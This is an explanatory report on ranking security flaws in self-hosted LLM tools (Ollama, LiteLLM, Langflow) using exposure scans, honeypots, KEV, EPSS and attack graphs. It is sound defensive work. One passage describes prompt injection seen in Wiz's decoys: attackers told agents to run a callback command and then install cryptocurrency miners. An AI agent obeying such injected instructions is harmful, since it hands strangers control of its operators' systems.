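|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | FOFA | 20 April 2025 | Services on port 11434 | 155,423 |
| Censys | Its own scans | One day in September 2025 | Machines, before and after removing suspected decoys | 21,100 and 10,600 |
| Girnus and colleagues | Shodan | September to mid-December 2025 | Servers that ran Ollama at any time | Nearly 230,000 |
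| Xu and colleagues | Their own study | 362 days | Ollama servers seen over the whole period | 152,137 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Shodan | 2026 | Matches in one search | Nearly 20,000 |

The third row comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, published by the security company Trend Micro. Elzer and colleagues cite the result from Xu and colleagues.

Two of the largest counts cover months, so a server that changes its address can appear in them several times. If 20,000 servers were online at any moment and each got a new address every week, a list kept for 15 weeks would contain 300,000 addresses. Such a list can also include servers that their owners closed on the second day. Girnus and colleagues treat just over 113,000 of their 230,000 servers as confirmed, because only those gave the expected reply to a basic status request.

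Time is a weaker explanation for the result from Hou and colleagues, because they give a single date and four in five of the servers they sampled still answered. Some of the difference may come from where each company scans. Girnus and colleagues saw the number of Chinese servers in Shodan's data drop suddenly in early 2025 and suggest that Shodan may have stopped detecting them. FOFA still found 56,593 services in China that April across all the products, more than in any country except the United States.

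Counts also depend on which ports are searched and what is counted. The FOFA query for Ollama included the usual port, 11434, but Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on other ports, which a query limited to 11434 would miss. Censys counted only machines and left out servers listed under a website name. These differences partly offset each other, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

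### Decoys

Security companies and researchers also run honeypots, which are fake servers that record what attackers do. Honeypots are built to look open, so they are likely to appear in counts of exposed systems. Censys's September 2025 study comes closest to measuring how many Ollama servers are fake.

Censys first found Ollama on 21,100 machines, more than half of them on one of Amazon's networks. Over 70% of those Amazon machines appeared to run at least 49 different services, which is unusual for a real server. No machine with Ollama on the network of Hetzner, a German hosting company, had more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were probably honeypots and removed every machine with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

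So roughly half the original count may have been decoys, but Censys didn't test its rule on machines it knew to be real or fake. The rule could remove a real address that many customers share. It would also keep a decoy that imitates only one product.

Elzer and colleagues built such a decoy, called Ollure. It imitates only Ollama and opens only Ollama's usual port. It lists models that it doesn't have and delays its replies, including by more than 50 seconds when a visitor switches to another model. The more advanced version answers simple sums and repeats a word when asked. The team ran four copies for 84 days to record attacks. Someone counting services would probably not have recognized any of them as fake.

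Censys also sent the remaining 10,600 servers questions about their purpose and instructions, and about 1,500 answered at least one. The others may have been slow, had no working model or refused the request, so 1,500 is closer to a minimum for the servers that strangers could use that day. Some of the servers that answered could still have been decoys with prepared replies. In the sample from Hou and colleagues, 57% of Ollama servers answered a request to generate text, compared with about 15% in the Censys test. Different requests and waiting times could account for some of that difference.

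Decoys could distort the n8n figures too. A researcher who wants to attract attackers has a reason to advertise an old version with a well-known flaw. If many such decoys remained in Censys's data, the reported share of vulnerable servers would be too high.

Elzer and colleagues know the addresses of four fake servers, so they could look them up in Shodan, Censys and FOFA and see which engines label them as decoys. A larger test could include real servers whose owners agreed to take part, to measure how often each engine misses real servers or mistakes them for decoys.

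### Which products count as AI

The totals from Hou and colleagues (320,102) and Censys (267,915) are fairly close, but they cover different software. Hou and colleagues didn't look for n8n or OpenClaw, which together make up more than 60% of Censys's total. They included Jupyter Notebook, which many people use for ordinary data analysis, and FastAPI, a general tool for building web services. Those two account for about 29,000 of their matches, and many of these servers may have no connection to an LLM.

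The same problem applies to n8n, which began as a tool for automating office work. An n8n server that copies orders into a spreadsheet counts as AI infrastructure even if it uses no model. Such a server may still need an urgent update, but including it makes the total a poor measure of how many organisations use AI.

Software that a cloud provider installs by default can also inflate scan counts. Girnus and colleagues found more than 35,000 exposed copies of ComfyUI, a tool used mainly to generate images. They suspect that one provider installs it automatically on every AI server it rents out. That would greatly inflate the count, and customers may not know the tool is there.

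Smaller counts can be more informative when researchers check what each server offers. Girnus and colleagues found 1,467 exposed MCP servers, and 70 machines offered a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs database commands. If such a server requires no login, a stranger could use the tool to read the database without exploiting a software flaw. Fenmoor's MCP server would pose a similar risk if someone connected it to the internet, even if a scanner found no CVE in it.

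## What do threat feeds add to a list of vulnerabilities?

A scan of Fenmoor's machines could produce a long list of flaws in Ollama, LiteLLM and Langflow, and an internet search could show which of these programs outsiders can reach. Neither would show whether anyone is attacking them. Threat feeds provide that evidence in four forms: lists of flaws that attackers have used, forecasts of which flaws they will use next, records of attacks on decoy servers, and indicators of compromise, which are traces that attacks leave.

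### Lists of exploited vulnerabilities

To add a flaw to its KEV list, CISA needs reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts and attacks on decoy systems also count, because the attacker meant to succeed. Scanning for the flaw doesn't count, nor does publishing a proof of concept, which demonstrates how an attack would work. A flaw can therefore be in KEV even if nobody has used it to break into a real company.

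Much of the evidence of exploitation comes from security companies, researchers and government partners. SecurityWeek reports that CISA's analysts also search public sources every day, and that CISA updates the list within 24 hours of getting such evidence. CISA also buys commercial threat data, including detections from decoys, according to SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*.

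The list leaves out many exploited flaws on purpose. Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, explains in *KEVology* that a flaw must also matter to US federal civilian agencies or to systems they care about, such as critical infrastructure. Every addition obliges more than 100 agencies to act, so a mistaken entry wastes a lot of work, and CISA has good reason to wait for solid evidence. The list also excludes flaws without a clear remedy, such as a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, which was still missing in early 2026.

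VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, publishes a broader list than CISA's. A flaw can be included even if it has no fix and no connection to the US government. In 2024 the list contained everything in CISA's plus about 80% more, with a citation for each entry, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. For about 23% of them, the earliest evidence of attacks dated from on or before the day the CVE was published.

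VulnCheck gets most of its evidence from others. In those six months, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. The non-profit Shadowserver was first for 57. According to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, Shadowserver also publishes its own list, compiled from a worldwide network of decoys. If a flaw appears in three lists, all three entries may therefore come from one set of decoys.

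Langflow shows how much the choice of list can matter. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) names 12 Langflow flaws that VulnCheck had listed as exploited by 11 August 2026. CISA had listed only six of them. The table shows those six, with EPSS scores published by Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks.

| Langflow flaw | VulnCheck listed it | CISA listed it | Days between | EPSS score |
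|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 | 100% |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 | 83.64% |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 | 56.27% |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 | 99.84% |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 | 29.05% |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 | 17.35% |

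The median gap was 17 days, and two of the flaws took CISA about four and five months longer than VulnCheck. These delays don't necessarily contradict CISA's 24-hour target, because the 24 hours start only when the agency has evidence it accepts. A firm using Langflow would still have had a much earlier warning from VulnCheck.

Fenmoor has to compare these entries with its own Langflow version, 1.10.0. Langflow's developers had fixed five of the six flaws by version 1.9.2. They fixed the sixth, CVE-2026-9198, in 1.10.1, so it is the only one that Fenmoor still has.

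Even then, an entry doesn't show how an attacker would use the flaw. Beardsley checked all 1,488 flaws in KEV on 14 January 2026 and found that 483, or 32%, could let an outsider take control of a system remotely without a login or any action by the victim. Attackers can use many of the others only after they have got in some other way or persuaded someone to open a malicious page.

### How EPSS makes its forecasts

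FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes how EPSS forecasts attacks from the pattern of past ones. The developers collect information about every published CVE and daily evidence of which ones attackers are using. They train a model to relate the two and measure how well it predicts attacks. Each day, the model uses the latest information to recalculate the probability that attackers will use each CVE.

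The first version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It used 16 facts about each flaw to estimate the chance of an attack in the first year after publication, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Version 3 used about 1,500. EPSS now forecasts attacks over the next 30 days, so an old flaw's score can rise again if attackers return to it.

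The model's inputs include the type of mistake behind a flaw, published attack code, and mentions of the flaw on hundreds of websites. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the model also uses data on which flaws Shodan scans for. It learns to predict evidence of attacks, which covers about 12,000 CVEs a month and includes malware detected on individual computers. That is far more CVEs than either list of exploited flaws contains, partly because the evidence includes activity detected by automated sensors.

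The developers judge a rule for choosing which flaws to fix by three measures:

```
effort     = flaws chosen / all flaws
efficiency = chosen flaws that attackers used / flaws chosen
coverage   = chosen flaws that attackers used / all flaws that attackers used
```

They used the attacks recorded over the following 30 days to compare version 4 with a rule of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7 or higher under CVSS.

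| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4, set to give similar coverage | 6% | 47% | About the same |

Of about 239,000 scored CVEs, the CVSS rule would require fixing about 121,000 and the EPSS rule about 14,000. Each would miss about a quarter of the flaws that attackers used that month. No firm runs all of this software, so the number of fixes the EPSS rule would spare Fenmoor depends on which products it runs.

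Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one would score 1. The 0.633 is not the share of forecasts that were correct. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS and tested its own model, using data from a single date, 4 May.

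These results cover software of all kinds, and the model may do worse on AI products. It learns from attacks that sensors detect, and security companies may not yet have written detection rules for a new agent platform. If so, the training data would contain some exploited flaws labelled as unexploited.

EPSS also uses some of the same evidence as the other feeds. A flaw's score rises if it is listed in KEV, or if there is a ready-made attack for it in Metasploit or a test for it in Nuclei, two free tools that attackers and defenders both use. Beardsley found that scores stay high years after a flaw joins KEV. A high EPSS score for a KEV flaw therefore partly repeats what the KEV listing already shows.

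A KEV listing still matters when the EPSS score is low. In January, 353 KEV flaws had EPSS scores below 10%. The ten lowest were all in Apple products, where attackers often target only a few people, such as journalists. Fenmoor's Langflow flaw has the lowest score in the table, 17.35%, but attackers have already used it.

### Attacks on decoy servers

A decoy has no real users, so most of its visitors are scanning the internet or attacking the decoy. Some decoys only imitate a product's replies, but VulnCheck runs real copies of vulnerable software, which lets it record what intruders do after they get in. Garrity reports that attackers used 61 of the 495 newly listed flaws against these decoys, and that CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

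One of the decoy machines ran Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login switched on. VulnCheck started it on 12 May 2026, and eight days later an intruder had gained control through CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in how Langflow handles uploaded files. The intruder installed remote-control software and, on 30 May, ran a program that collected passwords and keys. VulnCheck investigated the machine and added the flaw to its list on 8 June, 19 days after the intruder gained control, even though it ran the decoy itself.

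Reiter and colleagues also describe an intruder who mined cryptocurrency on another Langflow machine for weeks. The intruder switched off the machine's audit log, leaving a gap in the evidence, and later used the machine to scan for new targets.

VulnCheck has recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws in its Langflow decoys. That total doesn't show how many attackers there were, because one program can repeat the same attack thousands of times. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its AI decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar attributes the campaign to three connected groups.

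### Wiz's 90-day study

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports attacks on decoys that included LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and Ollama. It describes the attackers' methods in detail but doesn't give the number of decoys, attacks or attackers, so it doesn't show how common each method was.

Wiz reports attacks on two flaws in the part of LiteLLM that connects to MCP servers. CVE-2026-42271 affects a page for testing a new MCP server before saving its settings, because LiteLLM runs whatever command the settings contain. Attackers entered a command that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and then sent back a valid MCP reply, so the test appeared to succeed. The command also deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory. The attack normally needs a login, but attackers can bypass the login by also exploiting a flaw in Starlette, a component that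 handles web requests.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-59822, lets a caller use LiteLLM's MCP functions with any made-up key, even the letter "x". Wiz's researchers found it, and Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* dates the first attack on Wiz's decoys to 7 July. Wiz's published evidence for these attacks is weaker, because its example is a request for the gateway's list of models with "x" as the key, and Expert Insights reports that the flaw gives access only to MCP servers. Someone looking for any AI server that accepts a fake key might send the same request.

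Fenmoor's gateway runs version 1.83.4. Upgrading to 1.83.7 would fix CVE-2026-42271 and the SQL injection flaw that CISA listed in May, but LiteLLM's developers didn't fix the fake-key flaw until 1.84.0. If Fenmoor chose its update from the May entry alone, it could install 1.83.7 and still have the fake-key flaw, which Wiz considers under attack.

Neither flaw is in an ordinary MCP server like the one Fenmoor's contractor wrote. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, used decoys in 2025 to look for attacks on MCP servers and found none designed specifically for them, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). Wiz's results don't contradict this, because the attacks it recorded were on a gateway, a year later.

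Wiz also reports prompt injection against decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED. The attackers apparently told an agent to run a command that looked up a web address they controlled. If the lookup arrived, they knew the agent had run the command, even though they couldn't see its answer. Some then installed a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz recorded the commands that ran but not the prompts, so the prompt in its article is a reconstruction. Without the prompts, outsiders can't rule out that the attackers ran those commands through an ordinary software flaw instead.

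After getting into LiteLLM, attackers looked for its master key and settings files that only LiteLLM uses. They also tried the default master key, `sk-1234`, and asked the model behind the gateway which model it was, probably to find out what the access was worth. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a `.claude` folder, which Claude Code normally creates. Whoever wrote these attacks knew the products well, although the people running them may only have downloaded the tools.

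### What decoys cannot show

Decoys can show that attackers have a working method, but not how many real companies they have harmed. An attack that works on a decoy with a default password and no firewall might fail at Fenmoor, whose gateway may have a strong password and a firewall.

The decoy owner's choice of software also limits the results. A study without a RAGFlow decoy could not record a successful attack on RAGFlow, which lets a model search a company's documents. Investigations of real systems can fill some of these gaps. Microsoft (2026) describes intrusions involving RAGFlow, a LiteLLM gateway and Kestra, a tool for running workflows. But such investigations miss victims who never notice an intruder or never ask for help.

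Decoys on the internet also reveal little about attacks that start inside a company. Fenmoor's MCP server is on the office network, where an intruder would first need to control another machine or trick the agent into calling the server. Attackers who choose a particular company have no reason to attack a decoy at an unrelated address, and careful ones may recognise a decoy and leave. Decoys therefore probably record mostly automated attacks on any reachable system. Fenmoor's exposed gateway faces those attacks, so decoy results are more useful for assessing the gateway than the MCP server.

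### Indicators of compromise

Fenmoor can learn from a flaw's listing in KEV that an attack is possible, and indicators of compromise can help it find out whether one has already happened. Investigators collect these indicators from decoys and real intrusions. Typical examples are the addresses an attacker's program contacts, the names of its files, and the hashes that identify those files.

Wiz's article includes a list of these. Fenmoor could search its rented machine's network records for connections to the server that supplied the LiteLLM miner, or to the mining services on the list. A match would be a good reason to investigate, even if Fenmoor had already installed the update.

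Searching for the miner's file would be less useful. Wiz lists it as `/tmp/.dbus-cache/gmon`, but the attack deletes that folder as soon as the miner starts. Fenmoor would have a better chance of finding the running program or its network traffic.

Indicators also go out of date quickly, since an attacker can rent a new server or rename a file in minutes. One address on Wiz's list belongs to an ordinary website that attackers broke into. Once the owner removes the malicious files, connecting to the site may be harmless. A useful feed therefore needs a date and a reason for each entry.

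### Indicators for model files

A model can be the means of attack as well as the target. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. An attacker can upload such a file to a model-sharing site and wait for people to download it.

Krawczyk and colleagues collected examples of indicators for malicious models. In one, the security company ReversingLabs had identified four harmful files in two Hugging Face repositories, including `glockr1/ballr7`. The indicators are the files' SHA-1 hashes, the repository names and an internet address connected to the attack. Another company, NSFOCUS, investigated nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user and found four related addresses.

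Fenmoor could hash each file in its copy of Qwen-7B and compare the results with the hashes of known malicious files. A match would be strong evidence that the file is harmful. But any change to a file changes its hash, so an attacker could avoid a match by adding a few meaningless characters. Repository names are even easier to change.

Similarity hashing is meant to find these altered copies. Methods such as TLSH and LZJD, which researchers developed to analyse malware, produce short codes that can be compared to estimate how alike two files are. A related method, deep hashing, uses features such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its structure and the way it divides text into pieces. A program turns these into a string of ones and zeros and counts the positions where two strings differ:

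```
known malicious model   1011 0010
downloaded model        1011 0110
```

These two codes differ in one position out of eight, so the models would count as close relatives. Real codes are longer, and someone has to choose how many differences still count as a match. The tool will raise false alarms if that limit is too high and miss altered copies if it is too low.

Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting these methods to AI but don't test them on malicious models. One likely difficulty is that harmful code can take up a tiny part of a very large file. A malicious copy of Qwen-7B could have almost the same weights as the original, so a tool that compared weights might flag the original too. Comparing only the parts of the file that can run code would probably work better. For a well-known model, Fenmoor could also check the file's hash against the publisher's, which doesn't require a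 list of malicious files.

The greater problem at present is a lack of examples. Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that collections of malicious models document few cases and have "very limited" coverage. A file that matches nothing in them could easily still be malicious.

Collections of prompt injections are larger but vary in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues use ratings from the security company HiddenLayer, which recommended four of the 11 collections it rated. One of the other seven has 602,000 examples but no labels showing which are attacks. Even a well-labelled collection can't work like a list of file hashes, because an attacker can express the same instruction in countless ways.

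### How many AI flaws have attackers used?

Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in the products of 50 AI vendors and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, but its own table doesn't support that figure. If the figure were right, a security team could safely leave most AI flaws until later.

The table covers only ten products, which have 770 of the CVEs. Expel counts 33 of these, about 4.3%, as having evidence of exploitation, so the published 4.2% appears to describe those ten products. Dividing 33 by all 1,250 CVEs would give 2.6%, but this assumes that attackers used no flaws in the other 40 vendors' products. Expel's own list of AI flaws in KEV includes two in products outside the ten, Ray and MLflow.

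The 33 is also unlikely to be a full count. Nine of the ten products have exactly three flaws with exploitation evidence, even though Expel tracks 30 flaws in Ollama and 161 in n8n. The article profiles the "top three" flaws for each of those nine products and the top six for Langflow. Expel seems to have counted the flaws it had chosen to profile. If it had profiled five for each of the nine, the same method would have given 51 flaws, or 6.6%.

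Expel also defines evidence broadly, including published demonstrations and high EPSS scores as well as reports of attacks. One of the three flaws for Claude has an EPSS score of only 0.97%, and one for Ollama has a link to a bug-bounty report. Neither would be enough for a KEV entry. Only nine of the 33 appear in Expel's list of KEV flaws, which would be 1.2% of the 770, and one of those nine is in the security scanner Trivy, which is not an AI product.

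For Langflow, though, Expel's count is too low. It includes six exploited flaws, all in KEV, while VulnCheck lists 12, which would be about 10% of the 121 Langflow flaws that Expel tracks. The broad definition makes the 4.2% too high and the limit on flaws per product makes it too low, but Expel's data isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

Garrity's count is a better starting point because it includes only flaws with evidence of an actual attack. VulnCheck added 28 flaws in AI products to its exploited list in the first half of 2026, and attackers used ten of them against VulnCheck's own decoys. The 28 were only about 6% of the 495 flaws added in that period, while software for managing websites accounted for a third.

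That 6% is AI's share of exploited flaws, not the share of AI flaws that attackers exploit. Dividing the 28 by Expel's 1,250 gives about 2.2%, but Expel's total covers several years and a different set of products. To measure the second share, VulnCheck would need to count all the CVEs in its own set of AI products, then follow them for the same length of time. Some of those flaws would also be too new for attackers to have used yet.

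Here too, the count depends on which products are included, and a narrower definition of AI would give fewer than 28. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) names the AI products with newly listed flaws, including all three that Fenmoor downloaded: Ollama, LiteLLM and Langflow. It also includes n8n and Budibase, a tool for building business applications, which many people use without a model.

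Any total also soon becomes outdated. Expel listed 11 AI-related flaws in KEV, the latest from 19 August. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added more on 2 September, including flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra. VulnCheck has also reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, a Langflow flaw that wasn't among its 12 in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. Fenmoor would do better to check the lists every day for its own products than to rely on an average for all AI software.

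## How are severity, threat and exposure combined into a ranking?

Fenmoor can't fix every flaw on the same day, so it has to rank them. Security teams do this by setting a cut-off, sorting by a score, following a decision tree, buying a vendor's combined score, or tracing the routes an intruder could take. These methods can rank the same few findings quite differently.

### Four findings to rank

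Fenmoor runs Langflow 1.10.0, which already has the fix for CVE-2026-33017, one of the Langflow flaws in KEV. Suppose instead that the firm had stopped updating Langflow at 1.8.0 and Ollama at 0.1.33. Together with LiteLLM 1.83.4, the firm would have three flaws to fix, plus an Ollama server that anyone on the office network can use without a password.

MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) explains that Langflow is designed to let visitors run public workflows without logging in. But the vulnerable versions also accept a workflow that the visitor supplies and run any Python code in it.

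| Finding | CVSS 3.1 | EPSS | In KEV? | Automatable? | Control gained | Who can reach it at Fenmoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 9.8 | 89.42% | Yes | Yes | Total | Anyone on the internet |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 9.8 | 99.84% | Yes | Yes | Total | The office network |
| Ollama, CVE-2024-37032 | 8.8 | 89.63% | No | No | Partial | The office network |
| Ollama without a login | None | None | No CVE | Not assessed | Not assessed | The office network |

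The EPSS scores are the ones Expel published around August 2026. CISA supplied the answers on automation and control.

CISA's severity score for the Ollama flaw is 8.8 and Tenable's is 9.8. CVSS version 3 has a public formula, set out by Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, which shows where the extra point comes from. For a flaw that affects only the faulty program, it works like this:

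```
exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
score          = exploitability + impact, rounded up, at most 10

CISA:     8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84    2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71 → 8.8
Tenable:  8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89    3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76 → 9.8
```

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each has a maximum value of 0.56. The two calculations differ only in the value for privileges, which is 0.62 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 0.85 if the attacker needs no account.

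EPSS scores need a date because they can change sharply within days. The Langflow flaw scored 24.7% on 8 June, according to Thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* (2026), and 98.4% in a 19 June entry by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer emergency centre. Version 5 of EPSS came out between those dates and is the likelier explanation for the rise. Attackers may also have become more active, but CISA had already listed the flaw as exploited in March.

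Some products may still show old scores. At the end of August, SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, listed an EPSS score of 6% for the LiteLLM flaw, while Expel listed 89.42%. SOCRadar's score was higher than those of 93% of CVEs, which is roughly where a 6% score ranked in early June, before the change. A firm that ranked flaws by SOCRadar's score would have treated one under active attack as unlikely to be attacked. Fenmoor can avoid this by getting scores directly from FIRST's free API.

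### A cut-off or a sort

The simplest policy is to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. All three of Fenmoor's CVEs qualify, so the policy doesn't help the firm decide where to start. Sorting by CVSS leaves LiteLLM and Langflow tied at 9.8. Such ties are common because the formula gives 9.8 to any flaw that an outsider can easily exploit over a network, without an account or a victim's help, to do the greatest damage to the faulty program.

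Sorting by EPSS ranks Langflow first, Ollama second and LiteLLM third. The gap between the last two is 0.21 percentage points, far too small to justify fixing Ollama first. The ranking also doesn't reflect Fenmoor's network, so it places an office server above a gateway that the whole internet can reach.

Some rules combine several sources. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, propose fixing a flaw first if it meets this condition:

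```
(in KEV or EPSS ≥ 8.8%) and CVSS ≥ 7.0
```

The rule uses threat evidence to choose flaws and then drops the less severe ones. It does no arithmetic on the scores, which avoids several problems described below. It is useful for shortening a list of thousands, but all three of Fenmoor's CVEs pass, so the firm would still have to choose among them.

### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in 2019, replaces the score with a decision tree, a short series of questions whose answers lead to an action. Hellsten and colleagues list the usual questions for a firm that runs software: whether attackers are using the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can reach the system, and how much a break-in would harm the organisation's work or people's safety. Software makers and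 coordinators, such as national computer emergency response teams, have their own trees because they make different decisions.

CISA's 2022 version ends in one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Its newer deadlines for federal agencies come from a similar tree. The LiteLLM and Langflow flaws are both in KEV, so both have a three-day deadline and require a check for intruders. The Ollama flaw isn't in KEV and the server isn't exposed, so its deadline is 60 days or longer.

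A decision tree makes a deadline easy to question, because Fenmoor can see which answer led to it. But wrong or outdated answers can produce the wrong deadline. According to MITRE, CISA's answers for the Ollama flaw date from 6 June 2024, six days after the CVE was published. At that time CISA recorded no exploitation and no published demonstration. CVELogic, a site that tracks exploits, now lists a public exploit. CISA also recorded that the flaw gives only partial control, which is hard to reconcile with its CVSS answers in the same record, which give the highest impact rating to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

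Keeping the answers to SSVC's questions current takes people's time. A study cited in *FORGE* (2026) had language models answer the questions instead. The models consistently overestimated the danger, and their answers agreed poorly with those of experts.

One advantage of SSVC for AI software is that none of its general questions requires a CVE. Fenmoor could answer them for its open Ollama server: attackers already look for such servers, they can automate the attack, and only people on the office network can reach this one. Someone at the firm would have to supply the answers, since CISA publishes them only for CVEs.

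### Vendors' composite scores

Many security companies sell a single score that combines these kinds of data. Qualys gives the Langflow flaw a Qualys Vulnerability Score of 95 out of 100. According to Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)*, the score reflects the CVSS score, evidence of attacks, how well developed the attack code is, and whether CISA lists the flaw. TruRisk, another Qualys score, rates the assets that have flaws. *Secure Your Generative Investments* (Petrocelli, 2024) reports that Qualys links more than 1,000 AI-specific detections to TruRisk and rates how critical each asset is, but the source gives no formula for combining them.

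Tenable's equivalent is the Vulnerability Priority Rating (VPR). The company's page for its Ollama check lists a CVSS score of 9.8 ("critical") and another score of 3.6 ("low"), which is probably the VPR. The same flaw has an almost 90% chance of exploitation according to EPSS. A customer can't tell whether Tenable has better evidence or older evidence without seeing the calculation behind the 3.6.

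A vendor can also change the calculation for all its customers at once. Tenable's *Reminder* announced that a new VPR model would replace the old one on 1 July 2026, and that existing data fields would switch to it automatically. A team's average VPR could therefore jump that month even if the team had fixed nothing and no new flaws had appeared.

The defence company Lockheed Martin has disclosed more about its own score, IronMiner. Hellsten and colleagues, some of whom work there, explain that it uses a weighted sum of 26 facts about each CVE, such as whether the flaw lets an attacker gain extra privileges. The company trained the model to recognise flaws in KEV and reports that it correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws there, but this is a weak test if those flaws were in the training data. About 30% of all CVEs also score 7 or higher, so if that is the cut-off for "high threat",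 the model reaches 87.3% by flagging a very large number of CVEs.

Fenmoor can't compare its three flaws using public scores. One has a 95 from Qualys, another probably has a 3.6 from Tenable, and the LiteLLM flaw has no public score. A subscription to either product would provide the missing scores.

### Routes to keys and data

An attack-path graph shows what an intruder could reach from each part of a system. Each machine, account or data store is a point. The software draws an arrow from one point to another if an attacker at the first can get to the second through a flaw, a stored key or a missing login. It then searches for every route from the internet, or from an ordinary office computer, to something valuable.

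```
internet          --CVE-2026-42208-->  LiteLLM database  --stored keys-->  model providers
office computer   --CVE-2026-33017-->  Langflow          --gateway key-->  LiteLLM user
LiteLLM user      --CVE-2026-42271-->  LiteLLM machine   --stored keys-->  model providers
office computer   --no login------->   Ollama            ------------->    processor, model files
```

The third line adds CVE-2026-42271, the LiteLLM flaw that lets someone with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. According to The Hacker News (2026), it affects versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, which include Fenmoor's. Its severity score is slightly lower than the other LiteLLM flaw's because the attacker needs a key. At Fenmoor, that key is on the Langflow machine, so someone who took over Langflow could use it to take over the gateway too. A list that scores each flaw separately wouldn't show this connection.

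The graph also helps in choosing between fixes. Updating LiteLLM removes both routes to the providers' keys, although an intruder on the Langflow machine could still spend Fenmoor's money with the key stored there. Updating Ollama fixes CVE-2024-37032 but leaves the server open to everyone in the office. Putting a password in front of Ollama would keep anyone without it from using the server or trying to exploit the CVE, so it protects more than the update does.

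According to Qualys, an attack on the Langflow flaw works only if the installation has at least one public workflow. If Fenmoor has none, the arrow into Langflow disappears. The graph may also lack an arrow from LiteLLM to Fenmoor's agent. The agent gets its model's replies through the LiteLLM gateway, so an intruder who controlled the gateway could alter a reply to make the agent look up customers' addresses. A graph based only on who opens network connections would show the agent calling the gateway, but no route in the opposite direction.

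Hellsten and colleagues tested how much an attack graph depends on the scores that go into it. They rebuilt the network from the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid and used CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner in turn to estimate how easily an attacker could exploit each part. The four methods produced very different results for where the risk was. Although the test used a power grid rather than an LLM deployment, the result applies to any graph that needs a probability on each arrow. A simpler graph that records only whether a route exists avoids the problem, but it can't show which of two routes an attacker is more likely to take.

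### The four findings ranked

| Method | LiteLLM flaw | Langflow flaw | Ollama flaw | Ollama without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | Fix | Fix | Fix | Absent |
| Highest CVSS first | Joint 1st | Joint 1st | 3rd, or joint 1st at 9.8 | Absent |
| Highest EPSS first | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | Absent |
| KEV or EPSS, and CVSS | Fix | Fix | Fix | Absent |
| CISA's deadlines | 3 days | 3 days | 60 days or longer | Absent |
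| Routes to keys and data | 1st | 2nd | Joint 3rd | Joint 3rd |

The last row is a matter of judgement. LiteLLM comes first because an attacker can reach it from the internet and use one flaw to get every provider key. The other findings can be exploited only by someone already inside the office network. Langflow comes next because an attacker can reach the gateway from it. Someone who cared more about the delivery notes that Ollama summarises might rank the findings differently.

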